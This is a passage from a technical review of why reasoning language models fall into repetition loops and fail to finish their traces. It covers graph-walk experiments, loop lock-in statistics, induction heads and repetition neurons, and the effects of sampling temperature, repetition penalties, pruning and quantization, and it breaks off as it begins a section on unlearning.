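The bias toward repeating an earlier choice must come at least partly from what the model learned, not only from copying what it had just written. The path in second place also stayed the same between visits 60.29% of the time, even though greedy decoding never selects it. Pipis and colleagues removed the bias by training on walks that slightly favored paths not yet visited. Greedy decoding then no longer repeated any path, and accuracy rose to 100%.

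In another experiment, hard choices and recurring errors both contributed to looping. The graph had ten paths, and the training walks took the right one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Once the model has tried a wrong path and come back, it can identify that path as one of the four and give it 0.125. If it still can't distinguish the other nine, it has to split the remaining 0.875 among them, giving each about 0.097, so the path that just failed becomes the most probable. With greedy decoding, the trained model visited its most frequent path 16.89 times on average.

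This resembles the divisibility problem on which OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student, made the same mistake several times. Continuing from the point where the student first identified a contradiction, at a temperature of 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 attempts and the student in 19 of 50. The student's trace later ended in a second loop, over a list of sums. When the teacher continued from there with greedy decoding, it looped in all five attempts. The repetition already in the trace may have caused the teacher to loop.

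### Why a loop is hard to leave

Each repetition makes the next one more likely. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) fed eleven models the same sentence up to 200 times in a row and measured the odds that each model would continue the repetition. These odds rose steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, typical odds ranged from about 400 to 1 in favor of continuing in one Llama model to over 60 million to 1 in one Gemma model.

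These odds determine how long a loop lasts. If Qⱼ is the probability that the model completes one more copy after j copies, then a loop that already has k copies continues for at least m more with probability:

Q_k × Q_{k+1} × … × Q_{k+m−1}

If a model is repeating a ten-token sentence and predicts each repeated token with probability 0.99, it completes one more copy with probability 0.90, but 20 more copies with probability only 0.13. If the probability per token rises to 0.9999, it completes 100 more copies with probability 0.90. A small rise in the probability per token is therefore enough to turn a short repetition into a loop that uses up the whole token budget.

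The sampling method can remove any remaining chance of escaping a loop. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p, so if the loop's next token reaches p by itself, no other token can be chosen. Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and p = 0.95. At those settings, Chen and Wang's formula implies that this happens once the token's probability before temperature is applied reaches about 0.85, provided the software applies the temperature before the cutoff. With p = 0.9 and no change in temperature, between 71% and 100% of the repeated texts Chen and Wang tested eventually became impossible to escape, compared with none when there was no such cutoff.

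Loops can still last without the cutoff. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for tables, lists and similar structured text 360 times at a temperature of 0.6. It looped until it reached the length limit in 59 responses with its default settings and in 53 with no cutoff. With no cutoff, the model could always have left the loop, but this was too unlikely to happen within 3,000 tokens.

*Circular Reasoning* measured next-token entropy and hidden states in two models as they looped. Entropy fell almost to zero when the repetition began. After several rounds, the hidden states at a recurring word, such as "But", pointed in almost the same direction from one round to the next (cosine similarity close to 1.0).

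They also looked at the models' attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. Both models gave most of the weight to the first tokens of the text and the most recent ones. This is normal, but in a loop the recent tokens are all repetitions, and their share of the attention kept growing. The researchers conclude that the model's focus on its own repetitions makes it more confident in producing them again. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes loops as a self-reinforcing state of low entropy, and tries to break them by changing the stored attention data.

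The measurements in *Circular Reasoning* are correlational. A model that reads almost the same recent text each time should have similar hidden states, so the loop could be causing the similarity. A separate experiment gives causal evidence that the recent text matters. After a statement had appeared three times, the authors inserted an instruction to conclude and answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B closed its trace within 4,000 tokens in 80% of cases. This shows that new text can end a loop, but not that attention is the reason.

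Pipis and colleagues also showed that training data can cause self-reinforcement. They returned to the graph on which the right path is hard to learn, and replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that looped endlessly between the start and the center. The probability of returning to the start then rose towards 1 as a loop went on, which had not happened without these examples. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns per walk increased from 6.16 to 33.52.

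Ordinary training text also contains repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) reports that researchers who trained GPT-2 on more repetitive text got more repetitive output, and that they found causal evidence for this link by limiting attention to repeated words during training. The paper notes that such experiments require researchers to train their own models, so they cover few models and training methods.

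### Induction heads and repetition neurons

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that do the copying. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which records at C's position that the previous token was B. At the second B, the induction head uses this record to locate C and raises the probability that C comes next.

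*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which removing induction heads from small models weakened the models' ability to learn from patterns in the prompt. This is causal evidence that the heads support such learning, though the mechanism is more complex in larger models, and it does not show that they cause reasoning loops. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a theory that induction heads cause loops when they come to dominate the output, suppress the contribution of other heads and make entropy collapse. The survey also reports that Mahaut and Franzon, in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), found two distinct mechanisms behind repetition, only one of which is copying of this kind.

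Repetition neurons are individual units in the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) compared where these neurons and induction heads occur. Both peaked in the same layers in Gemma-2B, but their locations did not clearly match in a Pythia or a Llama model. This comparison is correlational. The paper also provides causal evidence, because changing the neurons' activations changed the probability of repeated tokens. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Doan, Hiraoka and Inui reduced repetition by switching off neurons in certain layers, while preserving the model's ability to learn from the prompt.

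Lazaridis and colleagues also tested whether permanently changing a few neurons could prevent loops in complete responses. In Gemma 4 E4B, they set the output of three of its 430,080 neurons to zero. On prompts and random seeds not used to choose the neurons, loops fell from 18 to 2 in 96 responses. Five random edits of the same size in the same layer each left more loops than this one. The 31-billion-parameter model needed changes to 1,062 neurons, which reduced its loops from 13 to 3.

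Other results were weaker. Changing one neuron in the smallest model removed all 13 loops on the original prompts, but only reduced the number of loops on new prompts from 6 to 4. In the 26-billion-parameter model, the chosen edit did no better than random edits. The method used to rank neurons also produced very different rankings for different loops, even when the loops came from the same prompt. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found a general loop circuit.

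With larger token budgets, the two biggest models often switched from repeating a phrase exactly to another kind of loop, in which they repeatedly questioned and revised a fact for thousands of tokens. One kept returning to the title of a television episode and wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". The edit reduced exact copying but could not supply a fact missing from the model. This fits the distinction between what gets a model stuck and what keeps it repeating itself, although Lazaridis and colleagues did not establish the cause of the remaining loops.

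### What a higher temperature can and cannot fix

A higher temperature gives the model more chances to leave a loop, but it does not change which steps are more probable. The effect is easy to calculate for the earlier example, in which the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the easy step and 0.14 to each of five candidates for the right step.

| Temperature | Chance of the easy step | Chance of the right step |
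|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 23% | 15% |

At a temperature of 1.0, the model no longer gets trapped, but it takes the right step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% in the training data, so it makes many wrong attempts first. Raising the temperature further hardly helps, because the chance of taking the right step can never exceed one in six.

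In the graph experiments, too, raising the temperature could leave the model's output longer than necessary. Pipis and colleagues trained one model on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths before finding the goal. At a temperature of 1.0, it reached the goal in 72.25% of cases, and its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature worked much better when the model's errors were small, as in the experiment with equally likely paths. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and walks were no longer than those of a perfect learner. Real students resemble the first case. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped but still wrote considerably longer responses than their teacher.

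On LoopBench, most statement loops disappeared at a temperature of 1.0, but many number loops remained. In Phi-4-reasoning, the rate of number loops rose from 19.7% to 38.9% as the temperature increased. The higher-temperature settings also allowed a wider choice of tokens, so these changes may not be due to temperature alone.

Another common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. *Circular Reasoning* applied a mild penalty in all its tests of open models, but the models still looped. Stronger penalties can damage useful text, because mathematics and code need repetition. Chen and Wang found that one widely used method, DRY, lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. With a strong penalty, one of the Gemma models that Lazaridis and colleagues tested began to produce nonexistent programming commands,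 apparently because the penalty had made the real ones less likely.

### How an intervention could make loops more common

If unmodified models already have these weaknesses, an intervention could cause loops just by making the weaknesses worse. Suppose a model gives the right step a probability of 0.70 and an easy step that leads back a probability of 0.30. An intervention that makes the model less sure which step is right would move some of the 0.70 to other wrong steps. With greedy decoding, the model still makes progress as long as the right step stays above 0.30, but it always goes back if the right step falls below that, even though the probability of the easy step hasn't changed. An evaluator might therefore see few loops after a mild intervention and many after a slightly stronger one.

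An intervention could also make existing loops last longer. In the graph experiment, changing one training example in a thousand increased the number of returns more than fivefold. A long trace contains many points where the model could go back, so even a small change of this kind might determine whether the model ever finishes.

If this hypothesis is right, modified models should loop mostly on questions that are hard for the original model, and their loops should resemble the original's. Smaller models in a family should usually be affected more. Raising the temperature should reduce looping but not fully restore the lost accuracy. Pruning is a good way to test the hypothesis because researchers can increase sparsity in steps and see when loops appear. The hypothesis would be a poor explanation for output that the original never produces, such as the thousand consecutive full stops that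 Maccoby and Wang observed after unlearning.

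## How pruning and quantization keep a model from finishing

Pruning and quantization reduce the computing resources a reasoning model needs. When developers prune or quantize too heavily, the model often writes until it reaches its token limit without giving an answer. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure in two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers pruned the models with SparseGPT, which removes weights layer by layer and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response.

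The models that collapsed all repeated a sentence or a group of sentences until they reached the limit. On a logic question about Beethoven, one heavily pruned copy of the 32-billion-parameter model kept repeating the same few sentences about Beethoven leading an orchestra and therefore being a conductor. Another wrote only "The conclusion is true." over and over. Zhang and colleagues associate the longer loop with 70% sparsity and the single sentence with 80%.

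The table shows the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model. FOLIO is a set of logic questions, each with three possible answers, and Temporal Sequences is a set of questions about when a person was free, each with four.

| Sparsity | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 30% | 56.7% | 81.3% | 100% |
| 40% | 53.3% | 78.3% | 100% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
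| 60% | 0% | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| 70% | 0% | 32.5% | 19.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

Accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the three, collapsed between 40% and 60% sparsity, while accuracy on the other two held up until 60%. At 80%, the model did far worse than random guessing, which would get about a third of the FOLIO questions and a quarter of the others right, so most of its responses probably contained no usable answer.

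These scores come from one run per question and can't show whether the model had lost the ability to reason or only the ability to finish.

### Unfinished traces and wrong answers

Nguyen and colleagues separated the two failures by taking problems that the unmodified model had solved and sorting the pruned model's responses into correct, unfinished, and finished but wrong. They also used SparseGPT, with reasoning traces as the sample text. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a budget of 16,384 tokens. The MATH-500 problems came from the two hardest levels.

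| Sparsity | MATH-500: correct / unfinished / wrong | AIME 2025: correct / unfinished / wrong | LiveCodeBench: correct / unfinished / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% / 1% / 5% | 71% / 9% / 21% | 89% / 2% / 9% |
| 50% | 92% / 4% / 4% | 64% / 18% / 18% | 65% / 11% / 24% |
| 60% | 78% / 17% / 5% | 44% / 28% / 28% | 25% / 48% / 27% |
| 70% | 26% / 67% / 7% | 13% / 73% / 14% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

On MATH-500, nearly all the new failures between 50% and 60% sparsity were unfinished traces. Their share rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while that of wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. The 14-billion-parameter model in the same family behaved almost identically, with unfinished traces rising from 2.4% to 16.4%.

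Some of the wrong answers come from random sampling rather than pruning. Even the unmodified model would fail on some problems it had solved before if it sampled new responses. Sampling probably accounts for many of the wrong answers at 10% sparsity.

The pattern is less clear on the other two benchmarks. On AIME, unfinished traces and wrong answers each rose by 10 percentage points between 50% and 60% sparsity. On the coding problems, wrong answers rose from 9% to 24% between 10% and 50% sparsity, a larger increase than for unfinished traces. Accuracy among the coding responses that finished also fell, from 90% at 10% sparsity to 73% at 50% and 48% at 60%. Since responses to easier problems are more likely to finish, these accuracy figures may understate the damage to the model's reasoning.

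Counting only unfinished responses can miss a loss of accuracy caused by pruning. At 50% sparsity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on AIME fell from 34.2% to 21.7%, even though the share of responses it finished rose from 70% to 75%.

Pruning affected small models the most, as expected if it worsens an existing weakness. At 60% sparsity, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to finish 72% of the MATH-500 problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B failed to finish 95%, compared with 30% for OpenThinker3-7B. However, the rates for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models were almost the same.

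### Right answers in unfinished traces

On MATH-500 at 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished traces and 39.2% of the 14B model's already contained the right answer, according to the Conclusive rule. The answer typically appeared after about 2,000 tokens, and the model then went on for another 14,000 without giving it as its final answer.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated what accuracy would be if these traces counted as correct. For the 7B model, it would rise from 70.2% to 75.2% at 60% sparsity and from 21.9% to 43.7% at 70% sparsity, compared with 85.1% for the unmodified model.

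The first of these gains looks too small. At 60% sparsity, 21.8% of all the model's responses were unfinished, and 41.4% of those had reached the answer, so the gain should be about 9 percentage points, not 5. The calculation may have used the stricter Explicit rule. Depending on which figure is right, between a third and three-fifths of the lost accuracy comes from traces that had reached the answer. The rest must come from wrong answers and from unfinished traces that never reached it.

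A larger token budget helped very little. Nguyen and colleagues let the unfinished AIME traces continue to 65,536 tokens, four times the original limit. The results for the 7B model were:

| Sparsity | Unfinished at 16,384 tokens | Unfinished at 65,536 tokens | Accuracy at 16,384 | Accuracy at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
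| 60% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 70% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At 50% sparsity, 36 of the 51 unfinished traces finished with the larger budget, but only 2 of those gave the right answer. At 60%, 10 of 68 finished and none was right, and at 70% none of the 97 finished. On this benchmark, moderate pruning therefore mostly made traces longer, while heavier pruning produced traces that might never end.

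For comparison, the unmodified model finished 20 of its 24 overlong traces, and all 20 answers were wrong. AIME problems that take the model more than 16,384 tokens seem to be mostly ones it can't solve anyway. The low recovery rate after pruning is therefore weak evidence about how pruning affected the model's reasoning, but it does show that a short budget was not the main cause of the lost accuracy.

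### Whether the model still recognizes where to stop

Pruning might have damaged whatever makes a model produce the closing thinking tag. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by replaying the unmodified model's correct traces under teacher forcing. The table shows the probability the pruned models assigned to the closing tag at the point where the unmodified model had stopped.

| Model and benchmark | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
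|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, AIME | 0.998 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.040 |
| Qwen 14B, AIME | 0.995 | 0.854 | 0.073 |
| Qwen 14B, MATH-500 | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.130 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, AIME | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.839 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, MATH-500 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.578 |

At 60% sparsity, the closing tag was still typically the most probable token where the trace should end in all three models. At 70%, the two Qwen models lost most of this signal, and the tag became too improbable to be chosen reliably. Its probability was still much higher where the trace should end than elsewhere. On AIME, the 7B model's average log-probability for the tag was −4.8 at the stopping point and −27.4 at positions more than 50 tokens earlier, a ratio of several billion to one.

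OpenThinker3-7B is the clearest example of a model that keeps this signal and still doesn't finish. At 70% sparsity, it gave the closing tag a probability of 0.58 on the MATH-500 traces, but when it wrote its own traces, it failed to finish 99% of the problems that the unmodified model had solved.

This is likely because teacher forcing brings the model to a good stopping point that it may never reach by itself. In an intact trace, the last sentences before the tag usually state a conclusion. If the pruned model follows its conclusion with a "wait", as reasoning models often do, it has to reach another conclusion before the tag becomes likely again.

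A further experiment removed the need to find the answer. Nguyen and colleagues cut the unmodified model's correct traces at a paragraph break soon after the answer had appeared and had each pruned model write 32 continuations from that point. For the 7B model on MATH-500, the share of continuations that never finished was:

- 0.2% at 40% sparsity
- 2.2% at 50%
- 15.2% at 60%
- 65.1% at 70%

The last two figures are very close to the 17% and 67% of problems that the model left unfinished when it started from scratch. The problems aren't exactly the same, so the comparison is rough, but giving the model a correct trace containing the answer seems to have made little difference to whether it finished. The median length of the continuations that did finish rose from 1,577 tokens at 40% sparsity to 3,203 at 70%, although the model had nothing left to solve.

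### A growing preference for repetition

If the models still assign a high probability to stopping in the right place, something else must keep them from reaching it. To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues measured Δ, the log-probability of repeating the previous paragraph minus that of moving on, at points where an intact trace has a word such as "wait".

| Model, on AIME | Unmodified | 50% | 60% | 70% |
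|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −13.0 | −8.4 | −3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | −15.3 | −11.9 | −9.6 | −5.0 |
| Qwen 14B | −13.8 | −12.4 | −10.7 | −4.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | −23.1 | −15.8 | −13.2 | −5.6 |

Δ rose with sparsity in every model. In the 7B Qwen model, the odds against repeating fell from over 4 million to 1 before pruning to about 150 to 1 after it (Δ = −5.0). Only the 1.5B model at 70% sparsity was more likely to repeat than not.

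The 7B model's Δ rose by about as much, from −16.6 to −4.6, at randomly chosen paragraphs that didn't begin with a word like "wait", so the shift was not limited to moments of doubt. It also wasn't just a sign of greater uncertainty, because the model's next-token entropy at the "wait" points hardly changed, from 1.55 to 1.44.

However, the comparison is biased against the pruned model. The unmodified model wrote the paragraph that made progress, so almost any damage would make that exact wording less likely. Copying the previous paragraph is easier because its text is in the context. Δ could therefore rise just because the pruned model has become worse at predicting the unmodified model's words. Over the 32 tokens scored, the 7B model's change of 10.3 amounts to only 0.32 per token. Testing whether pruned models repeat themselves more requires having them generate text.

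### How often pruned models enter and leave loops

Nguyen and colleagues did this with the continuations described above, which began after the right answer. They counted a paragraph as cyclic if it nearly copied an earlier one, then measured how often a cyclic paragraph followed one that made progress (loop entry, a) and how often it followed another cyclic paragraph (loop persistence, b).

These two rates define a simple Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. They are enough to work out the share of cyclic paragraphs in a long trace. If that share is c, cyclic paragraphs come either from the 1 − c that made progress, at rate a, or from the c that were already cyclic, at rate b:

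c = (1 − c)a + cb

Solving for c gives:

c = a / (1 − b + a)

A run of cyclic paragraphs lasts 1 / (1 − b) paragraphs on average. For the 7B model on AIME, the measured rates and the values they imply are:

| Sparsity | Loop entry (a) | Loop persistence (b) | Cyclic share (c) | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.026 | 0.029 | 2.6% | 1.03 paragraphs |
| 40% | 0.031 | 0.230 | 3.9% | 1.30 |
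| 50% | 0.043 | 0.283 | 5.7% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.064 | 0.327 | 8.7% | 1.49 |
| 70% | 0.085 | 0.307 | 10.9% | 1.44 |

Pruned models repeat themselves more. Persistence jumped to 0.230 at 40% sparsity, before the model had much trouble finishing, and then changed fairly little. Entry rose more steadily and roughly tripled overall.

But a cyclic share of 11% is far too small to explain why the model doesn't finish. If the other 89% of paragraphs advanced the reasoning as well as they did before pruning, the trace would only need to be about 9% longer. Runs of repetition are also short in this model of the process. After one cyclic paragraph, the chance that the next nine are also cyclic is 0.307⁹, or about 1 in 40,000.

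The paragraph counts support the same conclusion. From the same starting points, the 7B model produced about 39,000 pairs of neighboring paragraphs at 40% sparsity and 113,000 at 70%. Without the cyclic pairs, the counts are roughly 37,000 and 101,000, so the test counted most of the extra text as progress.

Part of this text is probably repetition that the test can't detect. The test misses very short paragraphs and reworded ideas, and it would count a sentence repeated for 10,000 tokens without a paragraph break as a single paragraph. In the chain, leaving a loop is as likely after fifty repetitions as after one, but Chen and Wang found that each copy makes the next more likely. A few traces may therefore get stuck in long loops even though the average run is short, but loops with paragraph breaks would have raised the measured persistence.

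The rest may be new text that makes no progress toward an answer. On MATH-500, pruning the 7B model to 60% sparsity raised the rate at which it began paragraphs with words such as "wait" from 7.1 to 12.3 per 1,000 tokens. In the 1.5B model, the rate rose from 8.1 to 23.7. A model that reconsiders its answer about every 80 tokens, in slightly different words each time, could use up any token budget without triggering a test for copied text.

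### What hidden states add

The model's hidden states also differ between continuations that finish and those that don't. Nguyen and colleagues computed the direction from one group's average hidden state to the other's at several sparsities. Within each model, the directions were similar across sparsities, with cosine similarities between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical directions.

Copies of the same model might have similar directions for almost any contrast, so the researchers ran two controls. When they shuffled the labels "finished" and "unfinished" in one copy, the similarity fell to between 0.32 and 0.43 on average. When they instead contrasted two random halves of the starting points, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.81, and lower than the value for the real contrast in all 15 comparisons. The shared model therefore explains only part of the similarity.

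They also tested whether a direction found at one sparsity could sort new continuations at another. They measured this with ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation of the groups. Transfers between the Qwen models' copies scored 0.92 to 0.99, but directions from shuffled labels averaged about 0.8 to 0.9 in those models. Still, the real direction beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones in 29 of 30 transfers, including those with OpenThinker3-7B.

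The averages only covered text up to the point where the unmodified model had stopped, so the difference was there long before the budget ran out. It may reflect a state that keeps the model from committing to an answer, or the two groups may just have already begun to write different things. Adding the direction to the activations is a better test of causation than the similarity, and it made the models finish more often.

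### Differences between pruning methods

How often a model fails to finish depends on more than sparsity. The table compares three ways of pruning the 7B Qwen model to 50% sparsity: SparseGPT with reasoning traces weighted by how much each step mattered to the result (OBC), SparseGPT with ordinary reasoning traces (RAC), and Wanda with general web text. Wanda removes weights that are small or receive weak inputs and leaves the rest unchanged.

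| Method at 50% sparsity | AIME: finished | AIME: accuracy | LiveCodeBench: finished | LiveCodeBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, weighted traces | 57.5% | 30.0% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| SparseGPT, ordinary traces | 32.5% | 24.2% | 37.4% | 32.6% |
| Wanda, web text | 47.5% | 19.2% | 52.9% | 31.8% |

Weighted traces gave the best results throughout. The model pruned with Wanda finished more often than the one pruned with ordinary traces but was no more accurate, so finishing more often does not always mean higher accuracy. Both models followed the general pattern of finishing fewer responses as sparsity increased. With ordinary traces, the share of responses that finished on AIME fell from 79.2% at 10% sparsity to 1.7% at 60%. With weighted traces, 43.3% still finished at 60% sparsity, so how much sparsity a model can tolerate depends on how it is pruned.

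Nguyen and colleagues tested only models that had learned to reason by imitating worked traces, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. Distilled models like these loop more than their teachers even before pruning, so models trained mainly with reinforcement learning might hold up better.

### Quantization makes traces longer

The main symptom is similar in heavily quantized models. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on mathematics, coding and science questions. One of the quantization methods they used, AWQ, measures which inputs to a layer tend to be large and rescales the corresponding weights so that rounding does less harm. The table shows the effect of storing the weights in 3 bits with AWQ.

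| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens on MATH-500 | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.6% → 47.0% | 5,156 → 23,444 | 24.4% → 4.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.2% → 91.2% | 3,937 → 4,842 | 45.6% → 30.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.0% → 80.4% | 4,629 → 5,357 | 44.4% → 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 94.6% → 93.0% | 3,735 → 4,277 | 57.8% → 48.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.2% → 96.0% | 4,494 → 4,612 | 76.7% → 60.0% |

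The smallest model lost nearly half its accuracy on MATH-500, and its traces became 4.5 times as long. Its traces grew even on the much easier GSM8K problems, from an average of 2,664 tokens to 16,263. The larger models lost little accuracy on MATH-500, but all of them lost accuracy on AIME, so testing on easier questions can hide the damage, as it can with pruning.

The critical step was from 4 bits to 3. With 4-bit AWQ, the smallest model still scored 83.0% on MATH-500 and averaged 6,321 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found that most 4-bit models performed about as well as the originals, while 3-bit models began to fail. In their tests, a distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks with 4-bit weights, but 64.2% when they pruned half the weights instead. Four-bit weights take up a quarter of the original space, so quantization saved more memory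 than pruning here, and it did much less harm.

Very large models may tolerate even fewer bits. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 83.1% unmodified, 84.8% at an average of 2.51 bits, and 78.7% at 1.58 bits. Its quantization method keeps some sensitive parts in higher precision, so these bit widths aren't directly comparable with those of the smaller models.

Across 28 combinations of model and quantization method, Lotfi and colleagues found that larger losses of accuracy tended to come with larger increases in trace length (a rank correlation of −0.73 between the changes in accuracy and length). Longer traces are therefore a useful warning sign, but a model can lose accuracy with little or no increase in length. With GPTQ, another method, the 3-bit version of the 14B model lost 5.3 percentage points on average while its traces became slightly shorter. The 3-bit AWQ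 version of the Llama model lost 14.5 points while its traces grew by only 5%.

### Right answers that quantized models abandon

Lotfi and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the smallest model's errors on 500 MATH-500 problems. They adjusted the prompt until GPT-5 agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. An error counted as "overthinking" if the model reached the correct solution at some point but didn't give it as its final answer. The other categories were logic errors, arithmetic errors, and a mixed group that included formatting mistakes.

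| Version of the 1.5B model | All errors | Overthinking | Other errors | Overthinking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 72 | 19 | 53 | 26% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 265 | 139 | 126 | 52% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 103 | 27% |
| 4-bit FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 104 | 38% |

FlatQuant also rounds the activations and the stored attention data, which makes it a stronger intervention than its 4 bits might suggest.

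One problem was to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The unmodified model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ version also reached 255, but then went through several other readings of "eight-digit" and never gave a final answer.

With AWQ, overthinking errors increased sevenfold and made up 120 of the 193 additional errors. With GPTQ, overthinking errors doubled, but so did other errors, so the share due to overthinking stayed almost the same. Abandoned answers are therefore typical of this model under 3-bit AWQ, but not of quantization in general.

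Some of the gap between GPTQ and AWQ may come from the sample text used to calibrate them. Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on mathematical reasoning traces and AWQ on general text. Calibrating on reasoning traces also matters in pruning, so AWQ might have done better with them.

The overthinking count is broader than the count of unfinished traces that contain the right answer, because it also includes finished responses in which the model abandoned a correct solution. Both counts suggest that a damaged model can find an answer and then fail to settle on it.

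### Where a quantized model departs from the original

Lotfi and colleagues next looked for the tokens at which quantization changes the model's behavior. They gave the original model and its 3-bit AWQ version the same text and computed the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at every position. For each token, they averaged the divergence over the positions where the quantized model had chosen it, leaving out tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times.

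The tokens with the highest average divergence included "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe", while those with the lowest were mostly digits, mathematical symbols and formatting. High-divergence tokens were 0.57 times as common as low-divergence ones in the original model's traces and 1.15 times as common in the quantized model's, so the quantized model devoted more of its text to hesitation and less to calculation.

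Divergence from the original model was highest where that model was already uncertain, with a correlation of 0.92 between divergence and the original's next-token entropy. Words of hesitation also tend to occur at these positions, where they were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that rounding noise can tip an uncertain choice towards "wait" and start an unnecessary line of reasoning.

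The same disturbance to the logits changes the output distribution more at positions where the model is uncertain. Suppose only two tokens are possible and rounding shifts the gap between their logits by 1. If the original model gave them 99% and 1%, the new probabilities are about 97% and 3%, and the divergence is 0.007. If it gave them 50% each, the new probabilities are about 27% and 73%, and the divergence is 0.12, or 17 times as large.

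Almost any disturbance would therefore produce a correlation between divergence and entropy, even one with no special connection to reasoning. The correlation shows where small errors matter, but it doesn't explain why they would push the model toward "wait" rather than toward moving on. Random noise should make "wait" less likely about as often as it makes it more likely.

Random noise could still make traces longer on average, because the problems on which the model hesitates more can add more text than the others save. Suppose the model reopens the question with probability r each time it reaches its answer. It will reopen the question r / (1 − r) times on average before finishing, or once if r is 0.5. If noise lowers r to 0.3 on half the problems and raises it to 0.7 on the other half, the averages become 0.43 and 2.33, and the overall mean rises from 1 to 1.38. At r = 0.95, the model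 would reopen the question 19 times on average.

Another possible explanation follows from Pipis and colleagues' account of loops in unmodified models. If quantization weakens the model's knowledge of the right next step, probability shifts from that step to several wrong ones, while "wait" loses less probability because it is a reasonable continuation almost anywhere. Nobody has tested this directly on quantized models. Lotfi and colleagues present their own explanation as an intuition about one kind of failure, not a complete causal account. They did find that making words like "wait" less likely shortened the traces, which is some causal evidence that these words matter.

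### Which weights matter most

The damage also depends on which weights lose precision. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each weight matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model contributes to behaviors such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. The "up projection" in the last layer ranked highest. This matrix is in the part of the layer that processes each token position separately.

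They checked the ranking by rounding one matrix at a time to 3 bits. Rounding a single up projection, which holds 0.7% of the model's weights, lowered average accuracy on AIME, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences from 65.2% to 48.9%. Rounding a low-ranked matrix in the same layer lowered it only to 63.6%. The model with this up projection rounded also wrote far more gibberish on AIME than one with the first layer's up projection rounded, and its total output was 45% larger.

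The ranking was not perfect. The first layer's up projection ranked last among the up projections, but rounding it lowered AIME accuracy to 6.7%, while rounding the last layer's lowered it to 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to chance. In three further comparisons, with other bit widths or another model, the last layer's up projection mattered more each time.

When the researchers quantized the whole model to 3 bits with AWQ, average accuracy was 46.0%. Keeping the last layer's up projection and its two companion matrices at full precision raised it to 52.6%. That recovered about a third of the loss, so most of the damage must have come from the rest of the network.

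## How unlearning produces incoherent traces and invented facts

Unlearned models often write meaningless fragments or answer fluently with invented facts, whereas heavily pruned models usually loop or keep reconsidering their answers in readable sentences. The training loss largely determines which failure an unlearned model shows, because most unlearning losses penalize the old answer without specifying what the model should write instead.

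### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text, −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which makes the text more probable. Gradient ascent raises the same loss on the forget set. If a training step could act directly on the logits at one position, it would change them by:

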